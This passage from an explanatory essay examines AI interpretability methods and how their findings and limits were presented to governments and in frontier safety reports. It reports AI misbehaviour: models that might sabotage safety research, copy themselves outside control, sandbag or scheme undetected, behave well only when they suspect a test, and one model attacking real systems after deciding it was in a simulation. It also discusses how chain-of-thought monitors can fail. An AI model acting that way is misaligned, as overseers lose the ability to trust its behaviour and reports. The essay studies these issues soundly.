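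4. Turn the internal feature up or down inside the language model, and see whether the output changes as the label would suggest.

In a common version, the second network rebuilds the activity as

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

and its training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

$f_i$ is the non-negative strength of internal feature $i$, $d_i$ is the pattern of activity that the feature contributes, and $b$ is a constant. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many internal features at once. Somebody has to choose $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two, and a different choice can give a different set of internal features for the same model.

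Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct a model's activity perfectly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reported that Anthropic's sparse autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation in activity at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of the model's behavior they explain could be higher or lower, because a small part of the activity might decide an answer.

### Circuit tracing

Sparse autoencoders give an auditor a list of parts. Circuit tracing tries to show how the parts work together to produce one particular output:

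1. Choose a prompt and one token of the model's response.
2. Replace the hard-to-read parts of the network with learned internal features that approximate them, keeping track of the error.
3. Calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to later ones and to the chosen token. This produces a graph.
4. Remove the weak links, and label and group what is left.
5. Change some of the internal features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

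In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated internal features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step than its own statement to that effect would be.

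The researchers also wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of the mechanism. They picked short prompts and judged for themselves which results were satisfying, so it would be a mistake to cite the quarter as the share of the model's behaviour that researchers understand.

Orgad and colleagues point out that many such studies look only at the next token. A bank's refusal letter contains hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it.

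These methods can also give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists cases involving feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the large number of comparisons they were making, found what looked like a response to human emotions. An auditor should therefore check whether a method finds as much in a random network as in the trained one, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps in 2018.

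### Whether internal features help with practical tasks

An explanation method could be useful even if it captures only part of the computation. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well sparse autoencoders and a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's raw activity, detected harmful intent in users' prompts. The probe did better, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

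This result covers one family of methods on a task for which people had labelled examples. A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, so sparse autoencoders could still be the better choice for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. On this task, though, splitting the network's activity into readable parts made detection worse.

Tests of methods for changing a model's behaviour give similar results. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a language model.

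### The 2026 work on individual neurons

In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gave a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counted each direction, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

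By comparison, the median neuron in the very small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so these figures don't measure progress on a single scale. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, warns that the 90% depends on how many weak responses are counted and what qualifies as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew, but a stricter reader might count two.

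Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with more detailed tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, since a description that mentioned only Colorado would do well because few random passages are about Colorado.

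*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% rise in error allowed, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token was about 20 times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. If this result holds, each neuron may be readable while the explanation of any one token gets longer, the same problem Lipton saw in long lists of rules.

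In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at the same time* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which an automatic description based only on when the neuron fires had missed.

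The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since Cammarata counted a neuron's jobs across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap counted unrelated contributions on a single occasion. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons could describe a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. If that holds up, auditors could avoid the reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders introduce.

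All these results come from models whose internals are public. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the work should carry over to the leading companies' private designs, but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

### Evidence of presence and evidence of absence

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank's language model refuses people because they are divorced. The methods support some conclusions much better than others:

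- **They can show that an internal feature is present.** If part of the network is active whenever a file mentions divorce, and the same search finds nothing comparable in a random network, the model represents divorce. It may also do so when the written reasoning never mentions it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found internal reasoning that did not appear in the output. But a model that only summarises the file would also need to represent divorce, so its presence does not show that it affected the decision.
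- **They can show that changing an internal feature changes behaviour.** If the auditor switches it off for one applicant and the refusal becomes an approval, the decision depended on it. If nothing happens, the conclusion is weaker. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so another part of the network may have done the same work.
- **They cannot yet show that a dangerous mechanism is absent.** The auditor would have to search the whole network, recognise the mechanism in whatever form it took, and know that no other input would activate it. In a network with a million neurons, 2% to 4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understands. Behaviour can mislead here too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous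 knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

A search that finds nothing still counts for something if people know how often such a search succeeds. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial estimate of the chance that divorce decided a refusal, and $a$ the chance that the written reasoning would mention it if it had. If the reasoning never gives divorce as a reason when it played no part, the chance that remains after the auditor finds no mention is

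$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)}$$

If the chance starts at 10%, silence lowers it to about 3% when $a$ is 70%, roughly the average in Young's test. When $a$ is 25%, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's test, the chance falls only to about 8%. Those rates come from hints in exam questions, so the auditor would need a separate measurement for loan files. The same formula works for a search of the network's internals. Researchers can estimate $a$ for such a search by planting mechanisms in a model and counting how many an auditor finds, but the estimate is useful only if the planted mechanisms resemble those that training might produce on its own.

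## What companies, investors and experts told governments about interpretability

In November 2023 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter about AI regulation. The letter acknowledged that advocates of safety guidelines often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can follow their logic, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this guaranteed the integrity of open-source models. The signatories were Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta; the programmer John Carmack; the economist Tyler Cowen; and about a dozen others.

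The firm later used the same sentence in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also made the claim at a Senate forum, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI. The firm did not say which advancements it meant or cite a source for them.

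Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* favours open-source AI, partly because academics cannot afford to build large models themselves, and warns that overbearing regulation could hand leadership to China. The sentence supported this argument by dismissing the concern that nobody can check how a model works, which would be a reason for caution before releasing it to everyone.

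Even if the black box problem had been solved, the firm's conclusion about open-source models would not follow. Someone who downloads a model that researchers fully understand can still alter or misuse it. Publishing a model also does not make it understandable. IBM's *What is black box AI?* describes even open-source models as "ultimately black boxes", because users still cannot interpret what happens in each layer. The firm could have made a better argument by pointing out that outside researchers need access to a model to study its internals, and that much of the public evidence on internal features comes from open models.

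### Objections and concessions

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus" (Lovely, *Lies and deception*, 2024) and said it was too far from the truth to be a reasonable misinterpretation. Also in 2024, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thought it "quite accurate" to say that people do not understand how neural networks work. In January 2025, 14 months after the letter, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, gave a long list of problems the field had yet to solve.

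Two of the people behind the claim have admitted that it was wrong. Carmack called the statement "clearly incorrect" and explained that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, though he added that he did not care much about the issue. Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement was not true, but according to Lovely he still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months later. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has asked either government to correct the record.

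Some critics also exaggerated. Lovely says Casado confessed to a lie, but admitting that a statement is false is different from admitting that one knew it was false at the time. *A16Z*, an archive of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a February 2024 post that said the firm had testified that the logic behind AI decisions was "now fully transparent", and raised the possibility of perjury. The firm's original claim was already strong, but it did not include the word "fully", and the firm made it in a written submission.

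### What the Lords committee did with the claim

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, and had a specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

The committee evidently did not accept that anyone had resolved the black box problem, although it cited Andreessen Horowitz on competition with countries that do not share British values and quoted the firm's warning that large AI companies might form a "government-protected cartel". It cited the charity Sense about Science to explain that people call language models black boxes because it is "not always possible to trace exactly" how an input leads to an output, although researchers were working on this. It also listed the difficulty of interpreting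 black-box processes among the reasons for doubting how soon the models should be used for high-stakes purposes. Its sources for that list included Microsoft and Google, which had more to gain than most from telling Parliament that their products were easy to understand.

The committee also used the firm's word, "interpretability", when it concluded that a language model for the British government could be very valuable "if challenges around reliability, ethics, security and interpretability can be resolved". It treated interpretability as a condition, although the firm had reported it as a fact. The committee thought it too early to consider language models for the legal system or critical national infrastructure.

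The claim reached a parliamentary committee in its strongest form but had no visible effect on what the committee wrote about opacity. The most likely reason is that the committee could compare it with other submissions, several of them from developers. Someone who read only the open letter could not have made that comparison. The committee, drawing on Andreessen Horowitz among other sources, warned about this kind of dependence, saying that officials without technical knowledge may come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts.

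### Whether research publicity was to blame

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its study of sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *EIS XIII*, published the same day, Casper (2024), an AI safety researcher at MIT, criticized how the company presented such work. He praised the experiments but thought that Anthropic relied on hand-picked examples and had not shown that its methods beat simpler ones at any practical task. He gave the statement "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" as an example of overselling. The statement is true, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that large models are now interpretable.

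Casper had tested his own expectations beforehand by giving probabilities to ten things that the paper might achieve. For each one that it did achieve, he awarded $1-p$ points, where $p$ was his probability, and for each one that it did not, he took away $p$. He counted three achievements and a total of −0.74. Since the total is simply the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities,

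$$3-\sum p=-0.74,\qquad \sum p=3.74$$

He had therefore expected between three and four of the ten and got three, which is mildly disappointing. His more serious charge was that the publicity seemed to have led to "at least one claim in a policy memo" that dismissed advocates of AI safety by saying that researchers had solved mechanistic interpretability.

A commenter recognised this as the Andreessen Horowitz sentence and thought the criticism unfair. Anthropic's team had been clear that the problem was far from solved. In the *New York Times* that day, Chris Olah, who leads the team, had said many challenges lay ahead, and the paper called it "unclear" whether its measures captured what the researchers cared about. The error was the firm's, and another commenter accused it of lying to governments.

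Casper accepted most of this. He agreed that Olah had stated well what remained to be done, but still wanted to know where the public had got the idea that interpretability was solved. He suggested that researchers write defensively, so that people with an interest in misusing their statements would find it harder, though he said this might not be worth the effort. Others in the discussion pointed out that striking results attract people to the field.

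The dates weaken both sides of this argument. A paper from May 2024 cannot have caused a letter from November 2023. The caveats that the commenter quoted were also from May 2024, so they do not show what a reader could have learned six months earlier. But Casper also linked to Anthropic's October 2023 publicity for *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out about a month before the letter. That paper had found readable features in a language model with a single layer. Anthropic's announcement was optimistic, saying that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was no longer science but engineering. If the firm was relying on this, it turned a result about one tiny model into a statement about the whole AI sector, and ignored the obstacle.

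There is no direct evidence that the sentence in the letter referred to Anthropic's research. It does not mention Anthropic, sparse autoencoders or mechanistic interpretability, and the last term comes from Casper's paraphrase. The sentence may refer to other research, or to none. Casper's advice about defensive writing is sensible in general, but it would have helped little here, because a firm that cites nothing can overstate a careful paper as easily as a boastful one. At least one signatory had not read the letter closely enough to notice the overstatement.

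### Amodei's essay and the US AI Action Plan

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are "often surprised and alarmed" to learn how little developers understand their own systems, and that they are right to be. Andreessen Horowitz had told the same government nearly the opposite 17 months earlier.

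In the essay, Amodei said he would bet heavily that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI models, a reliable way of finding most of their problems. He set Anthropic the goal of reaching roughly that point by 2027. He was less sure that this would be soon enough, because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. A policy paper that cited the essay as predicting that interpretability will work by 2027 would be presenting Anthropic's goal as a forecast.

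Amodei thought it too early for legislators to require companies to examine their models in this way, since it was unclear what a law should make them do. He preferred that companies be required to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability before release. Amodei has a commercial interest in light rules and in the reputation of Anthropic's research, but his advice on this point fits the evidence. No method can yet show that a large model contains no dangerous mechanism, so no company could comply with a law that required such proof.

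The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included a short passage on interpretability, control and robustness. According to the plan, technologists know broadly how large language models work but often cannot explain a particular output, which makes the models hard to rely on in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a research programme under DARPA, together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also recommended giving the subject priority in the government's next research strategy and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems.

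The plan reported the technical claim accurately. "Often cannot explain" is a fair summary of what tests had found by then, and the plan presented breakthroughs as a goal for researchers.

The plan appeared three months after the essay and contained a similar diagnosis, but this does not show that the essay influenced the passage. The passage cites no research, and the diagnosis was commonplace by 2025. The Lords committee had published a version of it 17 months before the plan. The administration's public consultation on the plan had also closed in March, before the essay came out. Amodei was mainly worried about dangerous behaviour that developers fail to notice, and he wanted companies to disclose more. The plan was chiefly about making AI dependable enough for national security, and this passage contained no request for companies to disclose anything. Showing influence would require better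 evidence, such as an official's account of how the passage came about.

The plan is not evidence of spending either. Its passage on interpretability includes no budget or deadline, and an agency needs money from Congress before it can run a programme. A later writer could mistake the recommendation, like DARPA's 2016 call for research on explainable AI, for proof that the United States has a programme for making AI interpretable, or even that it has the methods to do so.

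### Opacity as a reason to regulate

In Britain, a committee of MPs and peers has cited AI's "black box" problem to argue for new law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry that began in July 2025. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI.

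Its summary describes AI systems as black boxes that give no clear reasons for their results, and adds that people often do not know AI is being used on them. The committee thinks both problems make harm more likely, and gives examples such as software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

The later summary's sentence on opacity is less precise than the Lords report of 2024. The Lords wrote about language models, and said only that tracing an output was "not always possible". The summary covers AI systems in general, including short scoring rules that anyone could follow if the organisation published them. When such a rule flags a worker, the worker can't see why because the employer keeps the rule secret, and the employer could disclose it at any time. This is a small fault, since a summary has to be brief, but it matters for the choice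 of remedy. If legislators believed that no AI system's results could be explained, they might give up on explanations even where they are easy to provide.

The committee still called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. Its chapter on remedies deals separately with transparency and automated decisions. Usefully, none of the demands in the summary depends on progress in interpretability. A regulator can ban a use of AI, or fine a company for discriminating, without knowing what happened inside the network. Telling people that a system was involved in a decision about them doesn't require an explanation method either.

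The committee also objected that the companies that develop AI can pass liability on to the organisations that use it, which are often smaller and less able to identify risks or prevent harm. This matters for explanations too, because a bank that rents a language model usually cannot examine its internal workings, while the developer can at least try.

### The complaint that companies exaggerate their ignorance

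When a company says nobody can know why its model did something, it may be describing a scientific problem or avoiding a question. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth: What the Industry Pretends Not to Know About AI* accuses the industry of evasion. It argues that there is nothing mysterious about a model producing ethical text on one occasion and unethical text on another, because the model responds to text by generating similar text, and "we know how that part works". But it agrees with Amodei about the inner workings of the network, which it calls the real black box.

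This distinction is reasonable, but the general account does little to help an individual. A woman denied a loan by a bank's language model learns nothing about her own case from hearing that models generate text similar to what they are given. It is more helpful to ask which of her questions the bank or its supplier could answer today.

| What she might ask | Could they find out? |
|---|---|
| What information about me did the model receive? | Yes, if they kept a record of the input |
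| What instructions did the bank give it? | Yes |
| Would it have approved me with $14,000 in the account? | Yes, by running it again with that balance, several times if its answers vary |
| Did my divorce count against me? | In part. Changing "divorced" to "married" may reveal that it did, but if nothing changes, the model could still have inferred the divorce from something else in the file |
| What computation inside the network led to the refusal? | Only fragments of it |

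Only the last of the five questions requires anyone to examine the network's internals. A bank that answered all five with "AI is a black box" would be telling the truth about one and withholding answers to at least three, so the complaint is justified to that extent. It would go too far if it implied that the developers secretly know the answer to the last question, because researchers outside the companies have the same difficulty with open models.

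People who emphasise opacity for the opposite reason, to argue for stricter control of AI, can also overstate how little is understood. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their title with a flat "No", and compare today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares are right by that standard. They also guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, but nobody has a way to measure that, and the guess predates the 2026 work on individual neurons.

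They also report a success. In late 2024, language models tended to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined a small open model as it made this mistake and found strong activity associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for both, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, then noted that the same bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. A company would have been wrong in 2024 to claim either that it knew nothing about such an error or that the problem was resolved.

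It is hard to say how often companies escape responsibility by claiming not to understand their AI systems. In the clearest case in European law, Dun & Bradstreet Austria instead cited trade secrets when it declined to explain CK's score. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in that case, as under American credit law, a company gains little by calling its system unknowable, because it must still give reasons. The claim is more useful where people have no legal right to reasons, and the Joint Committee found British protection patchy enough that some people harmed by AI would get no redress.

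## Interpretability as evidence in frontier AI risk frameworks and safety reports

The largest AI developers write their own rules for handling the worst risks from their models and publish evidence that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic divides its evidence between two kinds of document. A *system card* accompanies each new model and covers, among other things, what dangerous tasks the model can do. A *risk report*, which the company expects to publish every three to six months, assesses the risk of catastrophe. Interpretability findings can appear in both. A company may rely on these findings when it decides whether to use a model, so an overstated finding can do more damage in these documents than in an open letter.

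### How a safety argument fits together

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Its first argument is about misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might deliberately do something that leads to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. The argument does not cover unintentional mistakes or careless code.

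The argument consists of eight numbered claims, which the blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, examined one at a time. Anthropic sorts misalignment into three types: the kind it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a broad range of inputs ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss ("context-dependent"). The total risk is then

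$$R=\sum_i p_i\,h_i\,u_i$$

where, for each type $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that a model has it, $h_i$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $u_i$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Claims 2 to 4 are reasons to think that the first two factors are small. Claims 5 and 6 are about the third. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would measure the quantities in it.

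Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning without writing it down or disguising what they are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is wrong, many of the others fail too. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of context-dependent misalignment is 1% and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of $h$. If the model can in fact hide its reasoning, the tests are less reassuring and the monitors catch less, so this one error raises both figures. If they rise to 5% and 80%, the expected harm is 4% of $h$, forty times as much.

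Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely, while experiments with deliberately bad training and the training that these models received each make it somewhat unlikely. Weak reasons can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail together. For example, if the odds of misalignment start out even, and two of the reasons each cut them by a factor of four and the other two each by a factor of two, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%, provided the reasons are independent. If one flaw undermines every reason except one of the two stronger ones, the odds fall only to 1 to 4, or 20%.

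According to Mowshowitz, these claims led Anthropic to a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" as its final rating because it was less certain than before. He agrees with the adjustment and points out that Claim 8, which rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, would have ruled out "very low" anyway.

### What interpretability could add

Anthropic's definition of misalignment refers to interpretability. A computation inside the model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. In the version Mowshowitz quotes, that understanding might come from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The computation doesn't have to be observable, and scheming counts even if it happens while the network produces a single token and leaves no trace in the text.

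This definition is unusually candid because it describes what safety researchers worry about and makes clear that they may lack the tools to detect it. It would also be easy to misquote as "Anthropic uses powerful interpretability tools to define misalignment", which omits five words and wrongly implies that these tools already exist.

For now, most of the evidence is about behaviour. In the tests behind Claim 1, the models were bad at reasoning opaquely, at leaving things out of their chains of thought, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. But a model that recognised the tests could do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz raises this objection, then adds that "the NLA evidence provides some reassurance". NLA is one of Anthropic's methods for examining what goes on inside its models. Here interpretability helps to establish whether the model suspected it was being tested, which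 is a more modest and realistic goal than establishing whether the model is safe.

Interpretability evidence is also useful because it can fail for different reasons than behavioural tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will pass every behavioural test it recognises, including any that researchers add later, but a search of its internal activity may still find signs of that suspicion.

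A search that finds no misalignment is stronger evidence against it when the search method catches more misaligned models. By the formula used earlier for the divorced applicant, a search that would catch 30% of misaligned models lowers an initial suspicion of 5% to only 3.6%, while one that would catch 90% lowers it to 0.5%. A detection rate measured on deliberately planted misalignment may not hold for misalignment that arises on its own. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

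The chain of thought is the other source of evidence about what a model was thinking, but training can make it less reliable. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" in Mowshowitz's words. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does.

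Members of the US Congress have faced the same difficulty. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, models attacked real internet systems they were not supposed to be able to access. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office quoted Anthropic's account of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 had correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The office complained that Anthropic had not ruled out this possibility when asked about "non-transcript evidence". A transcript can show that the model wrote that it was in a simulation, but showing that it believed this would take other evidence, most obviously from interpretability.

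### What the frameworks ask for

When Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said that the safety standards for much more capable models might require methods nobody had yet invented, such as using interpretability to show mechanistically that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. It called this an unsolved research problem.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the basic principle of version 3 of the policy as flexibility. Anthropic has to make a strong argument that risk is acceptable, but it can choose its evidence. Interpretability findings may therefore support the argument, but the policy does not require them.

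The change also affects what happens when the evidence falls short. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot provide enough assurance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. If interpretability research failed, the earlier approach might eventually have forced Anthropic to pause, whereas now somebody would have to decide whether the company's weakened argument was still strong enough.

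OpenAI gives interpretability a less prominent place. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) is organised around fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to expose bad behaviour. Interpretability is not one of the three headings, though an auditor could examine the network's internals. The company commits to explaining where each approach falls short. For instance, it had already found with GPT-6 Astra that monitoring is less informative if it relies on written reasoning.

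In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also started with models' written reasoning. It planned to have automated monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs that the model was working against its instructions. It conceded that once models could reason this way without the monitors detecting it, it might need further safeguards, which researchers were still developing. The framework did not yet include a plan for that stage, though a reader could easily mistake this statement for one.

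The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is closer to law than any company framework. Developers don't have to sign the code, but those who do can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The chapter's examples of optional safety measures include cleaning training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful chains of thought, and using emerging techniques to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent.

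The code is stricter about a developer's overall case for safety. A developer that has signed it must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. A company that relied on an interpretability finding would therefore have a reason to explain what would follow if the finding were wrong. This may encourage more honesty than simply requiring interpretability would, since a company could meet that requirement by including a chart.

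None of these frameworks requires interpretability, and that seems right for now. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for models that anyone can download. A rule requiring such verification would lead developers to claim it without having achieved it.

### What summaries did to two findings

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers located internal activity associated with this recognition and reran some of the tests with that activity suppressed. The model misbehaved more often in some of the reruns, so some of its good behaviour apparently depended on its suspicion that it was being tested. This finding is easy to trace in later summaries.

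Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safety evaluations included, for the first time, tests using techniques from mechanistic interpretability. This is true, but the statement mentions the method and not the result, which was partly a reason to trust the other tests less. A legislator who read the announcement would probably feel reassured.

The next version also omits the result. Orgad and colleagues write that Anthropic "analyzed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude", and list this as an example of concrete, well-validated interpretability research. The classification is defensible, because a finding that changes how people should read a set of safety tests is useful. But someone who read only this sentence would not learn that there was a finding, or that it was bad news. Each version is accurate, but the finding is lost when a version mentions only that researchers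 did the analysis.

Press coverage of the August 2026 risk report changed the meaning of a claim outright, though not one about interpretability. The part of the report on misalignment is headed "Autonomy threat model 1", and several of Anthropic's claims there concern "catastrophic harm". One of the eight routes to harm Anthropic considers is a model undermining decisions within major governments. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), however, describes the report as having a Threat Model 1, which concerns catastrophes such as biological weapons, and a Threat Model 2, which covers "smaller hazards".

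Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a brief for security professionals, repeated the phrase. It describes Threat Model 2 as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, which matches Anthropic's misalignment section, and says the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". The brief was right that the rating rose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first assessment of this kind, had judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". But a reader of the brief would conclude that a small risk had grown slightly, when Anthropic had become less sure that its models would not contribute to a catastrophe.

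The problem is partly due to the length of the original report. The executive summary of findings begins on page 9, but the list of limitations doesn't begin until page 67. It includes the possibility that models are better at covert action, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

### METR's review

In October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of the case for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher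 risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This version of the argument depends little on interpretability. METR's main reason for its conclusion is that the models cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, and that reason would hold even if every finding about their internals were mistaken. It would therefore be wrong to cite the review as an endorsement of Anthropic's evidence about its models' goals. Mowshowitz's heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", includes both parts of the verdict. Without the part about methodology, the heading would still be true, but it would suggest that outsiders had checked the argument and found it sound.

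Limited capability also provides less reassurance as models improve. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. More of the argument that risk is low will therefore have to rest on evidence about models' aims, the part that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

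The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

METR had much better access for the work it published in November, including extensive non-public data, but readers could check less of that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions freely, and they listed which kinds of evidence they could and couldn't discuss. They added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

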